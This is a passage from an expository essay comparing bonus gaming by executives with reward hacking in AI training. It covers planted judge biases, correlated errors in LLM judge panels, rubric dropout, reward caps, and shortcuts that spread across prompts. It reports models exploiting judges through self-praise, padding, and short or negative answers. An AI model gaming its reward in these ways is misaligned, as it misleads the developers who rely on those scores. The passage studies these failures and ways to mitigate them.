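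### Planting a flaw in the judge

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to know which of a judge's preferences the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

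where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the response has the planted feature. The feature was particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular format. No improvement to the rubric could have removed the bonus, because it did not depend on any criterion.

They tried each feature on an instruction-following task and on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature for its own sake, and its rubric score stalled or fell while the total reward kept rising. In the other two, the model apparently produced the feature too rarely to learn from it. A judge can therefore have a serious bias that does no harm until a model happens to find it.

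The six models began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478, generally sooner if the feature had been associated with good answers early in training. On the instruction-following task, for example, exploitation began at step 116 for the particular words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good work it accompanies. That overlap would also make such a bias hard to notice, since a judge that favors the feature looks accurate on ordinary responses.

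Without a planted bias, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. The models that exploited the other two features on that task scored between 43 and 45, so they lost most of the benefit of training but were no worse than before it.

This design lets researchers see when gaming starts, but it probably makes gaming easier than usual because the bonus was large and attached to a clear feature. Real judges have many smaller preferences mixed together. The ordinary judge may also have had biases, so a higher rubric score may not always have meant a better answer.

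### What an average can remove

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each judge's score has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average of $k$ scores is then

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-r}{k} + r\right]$$

The first part shrinks as the designer adds judges, but the second does not. The table gives the result as a multiple of $\sigma^2$:

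| Number of judges | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance only to 0.6, and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5.

The same formula shows how many independent judges a panel is worth:

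$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

### Reward models that share a blind spot

Researchers first tried this idea with *reward models*, which learn from people's preferences to score responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores from a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*. The combined score can be the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty when the scores vary widely.

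Suppose three reward models score a misleading response 9, 2 and 2, and a plain one 4, 4 and 4. The misleading response has the higher average, 4.33 against 4. The plain response ranks first if we use the lowest score instead, since the misleading one's is 2. It also ranks first if we subtract a tenth of the variance from each average, which lowers the misleading response to 3.24 and leaves the plain one at 4. But both cautious methods rely on at least one reward model giving the misleading response a low score. If all three give it a 9, it ranks first under every method.

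Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this happens in practice. They built ensembles of five reward models and used each ensemble to pick the best of many summaries. Some ensembles had members that were pretrained separately on general text, while others had members that shared this pretraining and differed only in their later training on preferences. A larger reward model rated the chosen summaries above the original model's 90% of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

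Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member gave high scores to the same feature. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, up from roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when they were rewarded for quality. When they were rewarded for factual accuracy, they became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. These models were tiny by current standards, but the longer answers under Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics show a similar pattern.

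Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explained both results mathematically. Suppose a model is trained as well as possible on the average of $n$ reward models, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. As $n$ grows, the model approaches the one that training on the reward models' expected score would produce. This is as good as training on the true objective if the reward models' errors cancel out, but if the reward models share a bias, adding more only makes the trained model follow that bias more closely.

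Suppose one trick earns an extra point from only one of five judges, and another earns an extra point from all five. Averaging the scores reduces the first bonus to 0.2 but leaves the second at 1. A model that would have learned the first trick if trained on that one judge's scores alone will now tend to learn the second. A low average error on ordinary responses does not prevent this, because training steers the model toward responses that the judges all overrate.

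### Are newer judges more independent?

Recent measurements suggest that judges made by different companies still share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. On one set of questions, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, and even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. On two other sets, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

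People often disagree about such questions, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 annotators as correct. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the sentences. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent judges on a test where it chose the better of two responses.

*RoPoLL* (2026) reports that the average correlation among 13 judges was 0.49 on datasets labelled by people and 0.71 on a dataset labelled by GPT-4. At those levels, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively.

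Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared newer models with smaller ones on 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

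The three leading models make few errors, but they often make the same ones. They are still by far the better of the first two panels, because the other panel's greater independence does not make up for its lower accuracy. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The larger panel was still less accurate than the three leading models alone.

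The three leading models are the obvious choice of judges for evaluating finished responses. They are less clearly the best choice for training, because a model could learn to exploit their remaining errors. A less accurate but different judge might expose some of those errors. Hossain and colleagues did not train a model against these panels, so their results do not show whether the extra variety would be worth the loss of accuracy.

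Cleverer voting rules are unlikely to solve the problem. Kohli tried methods that give more weight to better judges. Even when these methods used the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

### When several attributes do help

The evidence is more encouraging for reward models that learn to rate several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs. One predicts which of two responses people prefer overall, and the other predicts ratings for each attribute. The outputs share all of the network except its last layer, so what the network learns from the attribute ratings can also improve its predictions of overall preference.

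The researchers used the joint reward model to train a small language model and to choose the best of up to 405 sampled responses. They used a larger, separate reward model's score as a stand-in for true quality. With an ordinary reward model, this score rose and then fell in some tests as they optimized harder for the reward, but with the joint model it kept rising.

But the benefit seems to have come from what the network learned about the attributes, not from a more complex formula. The overall score worked about as well alone as when the researchers averaged it with the attribute ratings. When they instead trained two separate reward models and averaged their scores, the weaker attribute model worsened the result. In one test of choosing the best of many responses, the average did worse than the ordinary reward model alone.

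The larger reward model was also trained on preference data, so it may miss some of the same problems as the smaller ones. The results show that attribute ratings can make a reward model harder to exploit, at least for the length of the experiments, but the reward may still have left out something that matters.

### What happens to a quality that the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a designer who values several attributes of the world but uses a reward that includes only some of them. Limited resources force the attributes to compete. The paper derives the conditions under which pursuing such a reward indefinitely makes the designer's total value arbitrarily low.

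Suppose a designer values two attributes, $x$ and $y$, at $\ln x + \ln y$, and that $x + y = 2$. The best choice is 1 of each, for a value of 0. If the reward counts only $x$, the agent keeps trading $y$ for $x$. At $x = 1.99$ and $y = 0.01$, the value has fallen to −3.9. It falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero, since the extra $x$ never adds more than 0.7 to offset the loss.

In this example, pursuing the reward slightly does little harm, because near the best point a small loss of $y$ almost cancels a small gain in $x$, but pursuing it further does great damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that designers can do better if they update the reward as they go, or if the reward can refer to every attribute.

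Wang and Huang (2026) make a stronger claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They argue that every optimized AI agent, however it is trained, will neglect the qualities its evaluation does not cover. They say this follows from assumptions nobody could reasonably deny, mainly that work has several qualities, an evaluation produces fewer numbers than there are qualities, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has limited resources.

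Their model adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among $N$ qualities, with diminishing returns to each. The designer values quality $i$ at $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards the first $K$ qualities at $r_i$. The agent acts as if the weights were

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

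where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designer's values.

Suppose the designer values two qualities at 1 each, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation covers only the first, with a weight of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. The agent then spends 80% of its effort on the first quality instead of half, and the total value is 5% below the best possible. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, it spends 99% of its effort on the first quality and the loss is 23%.

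### Is the neglect inevitable?

Given these weights, neglect does follow, unless the best plan already puts no effort into the qualities that the evaluation misses. But the weights include an assumption missing from Wang and Huang's list, that some qualities have no effect at all on the reward.

Suppose a judge reads the whole response and reports one number, the sum of the two qualities. This evaluation satisfies the assumption that there are fewer numbers than qualities. Yet the sum is exactly what the designer values, and an agent that maximizes it will divide its effort equally, neglecting neither quality.

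Wang and Huang anticipate a similar objection and reply that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction and leaves all others uncontrolled. But in their model the designer's objective is also a single number, so one direction is enough if it is the right one. The gap in coverage makes neglect inevitable in the model, and the limited number of outputs does not create that gap by itself.

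In practice, no judge's score matches the designer's values exactly, so this counterexample does not mean gaming can be avoided. A sounder reason for pessimism is Skalse and colleagues' theorem that even a reward that covers everything can go wrong if its weights are slightly off, provided the agent can adjust its behaviour freely.

Wang and Huang also argue that gaming gets worse without limit as agents gain more tools, because the number of qualities grows faster than anyone can measure them. Their model does not support this. In the example with $\lambda$ at 0.5, when only one quality is rewarded and the total number of equally valuable qualities rises from 2 to 101, coverage falls from 50% to 1%, but the loss also falls, from 5% to about 0.5%. This happens because the agent still cares somewhat about every quality, and a reward for one out of 101 draws only 4% of its effort. An agent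 that cared only about the score would neglect the other 100 completely, but the model excludes such agents.

Designers can still follow their practical advice to change one quality of a response at a time, see how far the score moves, and compare this with how much the quality matters. For the medical rubrics, they could simply have padded a good answer with repetition and checked whether it lost points.

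## Do hidden weights, capped payouts or human judgment help?

Designers can try to deter gaming by keeping the weights uncertain, so that an agent can't tell in advance which measure earns points with the least effort. They can also change how the payout rises with performance, or let a person overrule the formula. All three methods have been used in pay, and each has a counterpart in AI training.

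### Keeping the weights uncertain

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham recommended not telling civil service candidates which part of the syllabus an exam would cover, so that they would study all of it. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer worked out when this advice is sound for pay. They contrast it with the approach of *U.S. News*, which published the weights in its law school rankings. Some schools responded by cutting the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores.

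The model builds on Holmstrom and Milgrom's. A worker has two tasks, one of which takes him less effort, and only he knows which. The employer wants both done. If the employer publishes the weights, no contract or choice of contracts gets both kinds of worker to do both tasks. To get a worker who prefers the first task to do the second as well, the employer has to pay more for the second. But a worker who prefers the second task gains even more from that offer, so he takes it and does only the second task.

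Now suppose the employer tosses a coin after the work is done. Heads, the bonus pays $\beta$ for each unit of the first measure and nothing for the second; tails, the reverse. A worker who has done only one task gets either a large bonus or none. If he dislikes risk, he can insure himself by doing some of the other task too. When one task costs him $\lambda$ times as much effort as the other, and he does some of both, the difference between his efforts is

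$$e_{\text{cheap}} - e_{\text{costly}} = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta}$$

where $r$ is his dislike of risk. For $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, he chooses:

| Dislike of risk ($r$) | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the costlier task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

If the employer instead announced a guaranteed rate of 0.5 for each task, every worker in the table would put 0.50 into the easier task and nothing into the other. The coin toss changes this only for workers who dislike risk, and those with an $r$ below about 0.4 still do only the easier task. An executive rich enough not to mind losing a bonus may be near the top of the table, where $r$ is low.

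Random weights encourage the worker to balance his effort between the tasks, but the employer has to pay him for the added risk. If the noise in the two measures is independent, putting the full weight on one of them exposes him to twice the variance from luck that an even split would. Ederer and colleagues prove that open weights are better if the employer knows which task is easier for the worker, if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough to do both tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. Random weights do best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk, and has measures with little noise. These results are mathematical and numerical, and the study includes no data from firms that tried random weights.

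Random weights also lose their effect if effort changes only the chance of success. Suppose a salesperson is pursuing two contracts, and a coin toss will decide which one earns her a fixed bonus if she wins it. Her chance of the bonus is the average of her chances of winning each contract. However much she dislikes risk, she does best by working on whichever contract is easier to win, because splitting her effort no longer gives her any insurance.

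### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests random weights in AI training. At each training step, the method ignores a random share of a rubric's criteria and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric so that GRPO compares scores based on the same criteria. The method adds no calls to the judge.

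They trained Qwen models on medical and science rubrics with about 30 criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the model's answers to separate questions with their own rubrics. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which is why it did not supply the training reward. Its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

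| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average score, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Dropout hardly changed the model's best performance, but it slowed the later decline. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected was also lower with dropout, at 29.5% instead of 37.3%. If the stronger judge is right, dropout reduced gaming, but most of the damage remained.

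The medical gain of about two points is less certain. Nearly all the results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one dropout setting, with a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical task, and the average score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. The run without dropout scored 23.2, so the lower-scoring dropout run shows no gain.

Many rubrics include the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. One medical rubric, on an elbow injury common in small children, has several criteria about the same age range. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The largest gain, however, was measured against the weaker of two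 runs of ordinary dropout. An earlier run of block dropout scored about a point below the better one.

### Why dropout cannot work like the coin toss

The worker in the economists' model balances his efforts because he dislikes uncertain pay. Nothing in training corresponds to that dislike. Yang and colleagues show that dropping each criterion with a probability of one-half halves every response's expected lead over its group. Halving every lead doesn't change which responses training favours. Rubric criteria are also either met or not met, so even a risk-averse policy would be in the salesperson's position.

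Dropout does make the signal noisier, and more so for some responses than others. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With half of the criteria dropped at random, both leads average 2. But the first is always 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 seven times out of eight. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an unproven intuition, that an erratic signal may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Their result on the expected lead also applies only before GRPO divides by the spread of scores. That spread depends on which criteria remain, so the division may account for some of the effect.

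In later experiments, Li and colleagues found that dropout gives little protection when a reward has only a few measures. When they rewarded models for correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the models first became brief and then gave only negative answers. With dropout, accuracy ended at 1.6% for the smaller Qwen model and 1.8% for the larger one, the same as with a plain sum of the three rewards. Gating kept accuracy at 25.5% and 45.2%.

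With two rewards, dropout preserved accuracy in only one of four tests. It dropped the auxiliary reward half of the time and never dropped the correctness reward. The earlier arithmetic helps explain the failures. In a group of eight with no correct answer and two short ones, each short guess normally gets an advantage of 1.73. If brevity is dropped, all eight responses score zero and the model doesn't change. On average, a short guess still gets an advantage of about 0.87, so dropout halves the push towards guessing but doesn't reverse it.

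A long rubric is harder to game than a formula with two or three measures, where one shortcut can supply most of the score. A template that satisfies one or two of 30 criteria earns few points, and a good answer can still earn points from most of the remaining criteria.

### The case for a straight line

Hidden weights make the formula harder to predict, whereas Jensen argued for a simpler one in *Paying People to Lie* (2003). He wanted companies to remove every threshold, cap and bend from their bonus plans, so that each additional unit of performance earns the same amount. He also wanted them to use budget targets only for planning, not for setting bonuses.

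Thresholds and caps give managers a reason to move profit between years, and Healy's evidence suggests they do so around caps. A bonus that rises in a straight line with earnings removes most of that reason. In Healy's example, the manager receives 2% of the earnings that count. If the 2% applied to all earnings, moving $15 million from next year to this year would add $300,000 to this year's bonus and take $300,000 off the next one, so he would gain only from having the money sooner.

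A curved payout schedule can reward managers for shifting results between years, even without a threshold or a cap. Jensen describes a plan that pays $10,000 for reaching 80% of the budget, $12,000 for 100% and $20,000 for 120%. A manager who hits the budget exactly every year averages $12,000, while one who alternates between 80% and 120% averages $15,000. PPG's payout also rises faster above the target than below it. If PPG earned its target of $7.90 a share two years running, with unchanged goals, the measure would pay 100% each year. Moving 79 cents a share from one year to the other would give earnings of $7.11 and $8.69, which would pay about 60% and 220%, or 140% on average, if the upper part of the curve is straight.

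Later theory supports this part of the argument. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) studied agents who can freely make a measure more or less variable without changing its average. Such agents can game any contract except a linear one.

Targets also give managers a reason to hide what they know. Jensen describes a sales executive at a beverage company who forecast low demand so he could easily beat his goal. The company planned production around his forecast and ran out of its main product in his region over a holiday season. A straight-line bonus that ignores the target would have given him no financial reason to mislead anyone.

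The size of the benefit is much less certain. Jensen thought that productivity could rise by 50% to 100% where such plans are a problem. His best evidence came from Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded how he and his colleagues held back output under a piece-rate plan. Roy's estimates of the possible gain ranged from 33% to 150%, but they come from one shop in the middle of the last century and are weak evidence about chief executives.

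### What a straight line leaves open

Jensen concedes that managers whose bonuses rise in a straight line with results can still profit from overstating those results, and that only good controls and heavy penalties will stop them. Removing the cap may even give more managers a reason to overstate. In Healy's example, a manager whose earnings are already $20 million above the cap gains nothing this year by inflating them, but without the cap he would gain two cents for each invented dollar.

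Under straight-line pay, a manager who stays in the job gains little from inflating accruals, because they reverse and lower his later bonuses. But costs excluded from the bonus formula, and the losses from cancelling research, may never reduce his bonus. Straight-line pay therefore discourages shifting earnings between years, but does much less to prevent real earnings management, such as cutting research, or the use of favourable definitions.

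Jensen's later work with Kevin Murphy put more emphasis on recovering pay. Romanek (2012), in *CEO Bonus Plans*, summarizes their view that boards without clawbacks are rewarding executives for lying. Clawbacks fit well with linear pay, though the evidence suggests that some executives would turn to real earnings management instead.

It is also hard to keep a bonus linear when performance is low, because it can't fall below zero unless executives pay the company. Some kind of threshold therefore usually remains. When performance is high, a cap limits what shareholders pay for a lucky year. Goals may also tempt people even without money attached. Jensen cites experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues in which the satisfaction of meeting a goal was enough to induce cheating.

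### Why AI developers add caps

AI researchers have moved in the opposite direction. Reward model scores tend to track quality up to a point, after which higher scores go with worse responses. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used several reward models at once and adjusted the weight on each one during training, to try to hold its score near the limit of the range where it was still a useful guide. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommended a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off.

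Caps address different problems in executive pay and AI training. The drawback of capping executive pay is that an executive who reaches the cap can save the surplus for next year. In the training described here, each response is scored separately, so a policy cannot carry spare points over to the next one. Training also searches persistently for whatever scores highest, and the reward model probably overrates many of the responses with extreme scores, so it makes sense to stop rewarding further increases. An exceptional year's earnings may also come from luck or manipulation, but boards usually have other evidence about how the company did.

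The Lagrangian constraint that Li and colleagues tested is a simplified version of the 2023 method. Its auxiliary weight $\nu$ starts at 0.5 and changes after each batch according to

$$\nu_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\ \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - a)\}$$

where $a$ is the share of responses that satisfy the auxiliary measure. The weight can't go below zero, so training can stop rewarding the shortcut but never penalizes it. By the time the weight reached zero, both Qwen models were already stuck, as described earlier. Two Llama models, which had more room to reason, did better with the brevity reward and kept accuracy above 60%, compared with 77% after training on correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers, they fell below 10%.

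The brevity reward in those experiments already had its own cap, at 200 tokens. Shorter answers got no extra reward, yet the Qwen models' answers shrank to about nine tokens. A cap removes the reward for further gaming, but a policy can still go far past the cap if that is the easiest way to reach it.

Flattening has a similar weakness when the measures are all-or-nothing. One rule that Li and colleagues tested replaces each measure $r$ with

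$$\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-4(r-0.5)}}$$

before adding them up. For a measure that can take any value from 0 to 1, raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds 1.43 to the reward, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.57. This favours repairing a weak measure over perfecting a strong one. But if each measure is either 0 or 1, a response scores −4.25 for satisfying neither of two measures, −2.25 for one and −0.25 for both. The steps are equal, so GRPO treats the result exactly like a plain sum, and the models collapsed in the same way.

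GRPO can also undo the effect of a flatter reward curve, because it divides by the spread of scores within each group of responses. If seven of eight responses score the maximum and the eighth scores slightly lower, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it falls short by 0.02 or by the whole range. Developers who flatten a reward need to check that the training method doesn't magnify the differences again.

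### Letting someone decide afterwards

A board can also keep the right to choose the weights after it has seen the results. Ederer and colleagues found that this can deter gaming better than a coin toss. Suppose the contract lets the employer put 80% of the weight on either measure and 20% on the other, and the worker reaches 120% of target on one measure and 80% on the other. An employer who wants to save money puts the larger weight on the weaker result, for a score of 88%. The worker expects this, which gives him a strong reason to improve whichever measure is behind. In the model, he splits his effort more evenly than with the coin toss, while his total effort is the same and he bears less risk.

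A board that wants to please its chief executive would make the opposite choice and pay 112%. An extra point on the stronger measure is then worth 0.8 and one on the weaker measure only 0.2, so the executive does best by neglecting the weaker one. Morse and co-authors reported this behaviour at companies with powerful chief executives. Discretion can deter gaming or invite it, depending largely on whose interests the person using it serves.

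Well-meaning supervisors can misuse discretion too. *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003) examines a bank that scored its branch managers on financial and nonfinancial measures and let their superiors decide how much each measure counted. The superiors put most of the weight on financial results, which defeated the purpose of a balanced scorecard. They also changed their criteria from quarter to quarter and ignored some measures that predicted later financial performance. Branch managers complained of favouritism and uncertainty, and the bank eventually dropped the plan.

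The bank's experience counts against the theory that uncertainty about the formula is useful. In the coin-toss model, the worker knows both possible formulas and the odds of each. But a branch manager who has no idea what her superior will value next quarter cannot protect herself by balancing two known tasks. She may decide that pleasing the superior is the safest use of her time.

Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that a vague standard makes people follow the spirit of a tax rule or contract, because they can't tell exactly how far they may go. But courts have no stake in the outcome and must give reasons for their decisions, which bonus committees often don't have to do.

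Deciding when to stop training is a simple kind of discretion that AI developers exercise. In the science runs by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200. Stopping there without dropout would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. The true advantage would be slightly smaller, because the highest of many measurements is partly luck. Even so, occasionally checking with a better judge and acting on the results seems to have helped more than randomizing the criteria through dropout. The two also work together, since the run with dropout had the higher peak.

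### Hiring someone who cares about the rest

A board can choose a manager whose own values make up for what the formula misses, instead of judging her work afterwards. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models this choice. In the model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two goals, such as profit and environmental performance. She knows more than the board about what each use of the money will achieve and how it will affect the measures. The board can base her pay only on the measures, and profit is much better measured than environmental performance.

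The board wants to give the manager strong incentives for profit, because they make her act on what she knows. Strong incentives for environmental performance would mostly encourage her to improve the score rather than actual performance. But when the incentives are unequal, a manager who shares the board's priorities puts too much money into profit. In the model, the board solves this by hiring a manager who cares more about the environment than it does.

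If all the measures and results are equally variable, the best share for the manager to favour is

$$\alpha = a^* + \frac{\rho_2 - \rho_1}{3c + k}$$

$\alpha$ is the share of the budget she would give to profit if nobody paid her for results, and $a^*$ is the share the board prefers. $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the correlations between measured and true performance for profit and the environment. $c$ and $k$ are the costs to the manager and the company of departing from the preferred share.

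Let the board prefer an even split, and set $\rho_1 = 0.9$, $\rho_2 = 0.1$ and $c = k = 1$:

| Manager | Share she would give to profit without incentives | Pay per unit of measured profit | Pay per unit of measured environmental performance | Average share that goes to profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the board's priorities | 50% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 63% |
| Cares more about the environment | 30% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 50% |

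The second manager's preferences and her pay favor opposite choices, and the average result is exactly the split the board wanted. This also lets the board reward measured profit more strongly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the usual way to protect a badly measured task is to weaken the incentives for everything that competes with it.

According to Chaigneau and Sahuguet, a company that means its environmental promises might choose a chief executive committed to them and then pay her mainly for financial results. Critics often treat such weak environmental incentives as a sign that the promises are empty, but shareholders cannot judge that from the pay plan alone. They would also need to look at whom the board hired and how that person spent money in earlier jobs.

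The board should hire a manager who agrees with it if the manager knows nothing relevant that the board doesn't, if the measures are pure noise, or if the measures reveal the true results perfectly. The model also assumes that the board can tell what a candidate really values. A candidate who cares only about money has an incentive to claim a passion for whatever the company finds hard to measure, and the model does not include a way to detect this.

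## How far does the evidence from executives carry over to trained models?

In 2019 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared a reward function to an *incomplete contract*, one that does not say what should happen in every situation. No company could list everything a sales manager must not do to earn her bonus, but fraud law, custom and her own sense of what the company would accept fill most of the gaps. A reward function has no such support. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI systems that could fill the gaps as people do, by drawing on the surrounding laws and norms.

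Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later modelled how much harm an omission can do, and Wang and Huang added that AI developers can see the structure of their formula unusually clearly. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. They define a contract as an action together with the reward for it, and argue that a reward reflects people's values only in the situations that its designers or annotators thought of. They also note that language models absorb many signals about norms from their training text, so these models start with some of the missing terms. It is less clear how much of that remains after training on a reward that ignores it.

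Parts of this comparison are loose. Stańczak and colleagues write that a model implicitly accepts or rejects the contract, but by rejection they mean that training fails to produce the desired output, which is nothing like a manager turning down a job. The basic argument still holds, because a formula can have gaps whatever kind of agent it applies to. The findings about executives depend more on the kind of agent.

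### Rarity in place of effort

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers dislike effort, so they favour whatever raises their pay with the least of it. A trained policy does not tire, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that has no aversion to effort and chooses whatever scores highest on a flawed objective. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind produces catastrophic results, and only limits on its capabilities prevent them.

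Models in training do face a kind of cost, because some behaviours are harder to reach than others. Many training methods penalize the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the standard formula for the result:

$$\rho(y) \propto \rho_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ before training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In their example, the original model gives a response with reward 1 90% of the time and a better response, with reward 2, 10% of the time. With $\beta$ set to 1, the better response appears only 23% of the time after training, because it was rare to begin with.

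The same formula gives the penalty for a shortcut. If a policy is trained to always give a response that originally had probability $p$, the penalty is $\beta \ln(1/p)$. That is 2.3$\beta$ for a response that appeared one time in ten and 6.9$\beta$ for one that appeared one time in a thousand, so a shortcut that is a hundred times rarer incurs only three times the penalty.

Even without this penalty, training cannot reinforce a response that the model never produces, whereas an executive can find a loophole by reading the bonus plan. Suppose a developer samples eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts. A shortcut with a probability of one in a thousand will appear about 80 times, often enough for training to reinforce it. One with a probability of one in ten million will almost certainly not appear, however many points it would earn.

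Models may also learn about loopholes from text. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to cheat could increase or reduce cheating, depending on the documents. They describe the work as preliminary, but it suggests that how often a shortcut appears in early samples is an imperfect guide to how hard it will be to find.

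The economic models also assume that effort on one task can make another task harder or easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares this to limits on what an AI model can output, where changing one quality of a response also changes others. For example, a model that can't yet reason briefly has to give up some correctness to be brief.

### One shortcut, many prompts

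A manager who inflates earnings has to do it again next year, and the manager of another division has to work out her own method. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behavior that training reinforces on some prompts can appear on others.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for responses that mentioned the creatures than for responses to the same problem that did not. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

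The reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own responses as training examples spread the habit further. The company removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too.

A more damaging shortcut could spread in the same way. There was some sign of this in Li and colleagues' gating experiment, where the model learned to be brief where brevity earned points and then gave short, wrong answers where brevity earned none. In this respect, the evidence about executives probably understates the danger, because one badly designed reward can affect tasks it was never meant to cover.

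### Risk, information, courts and quitting

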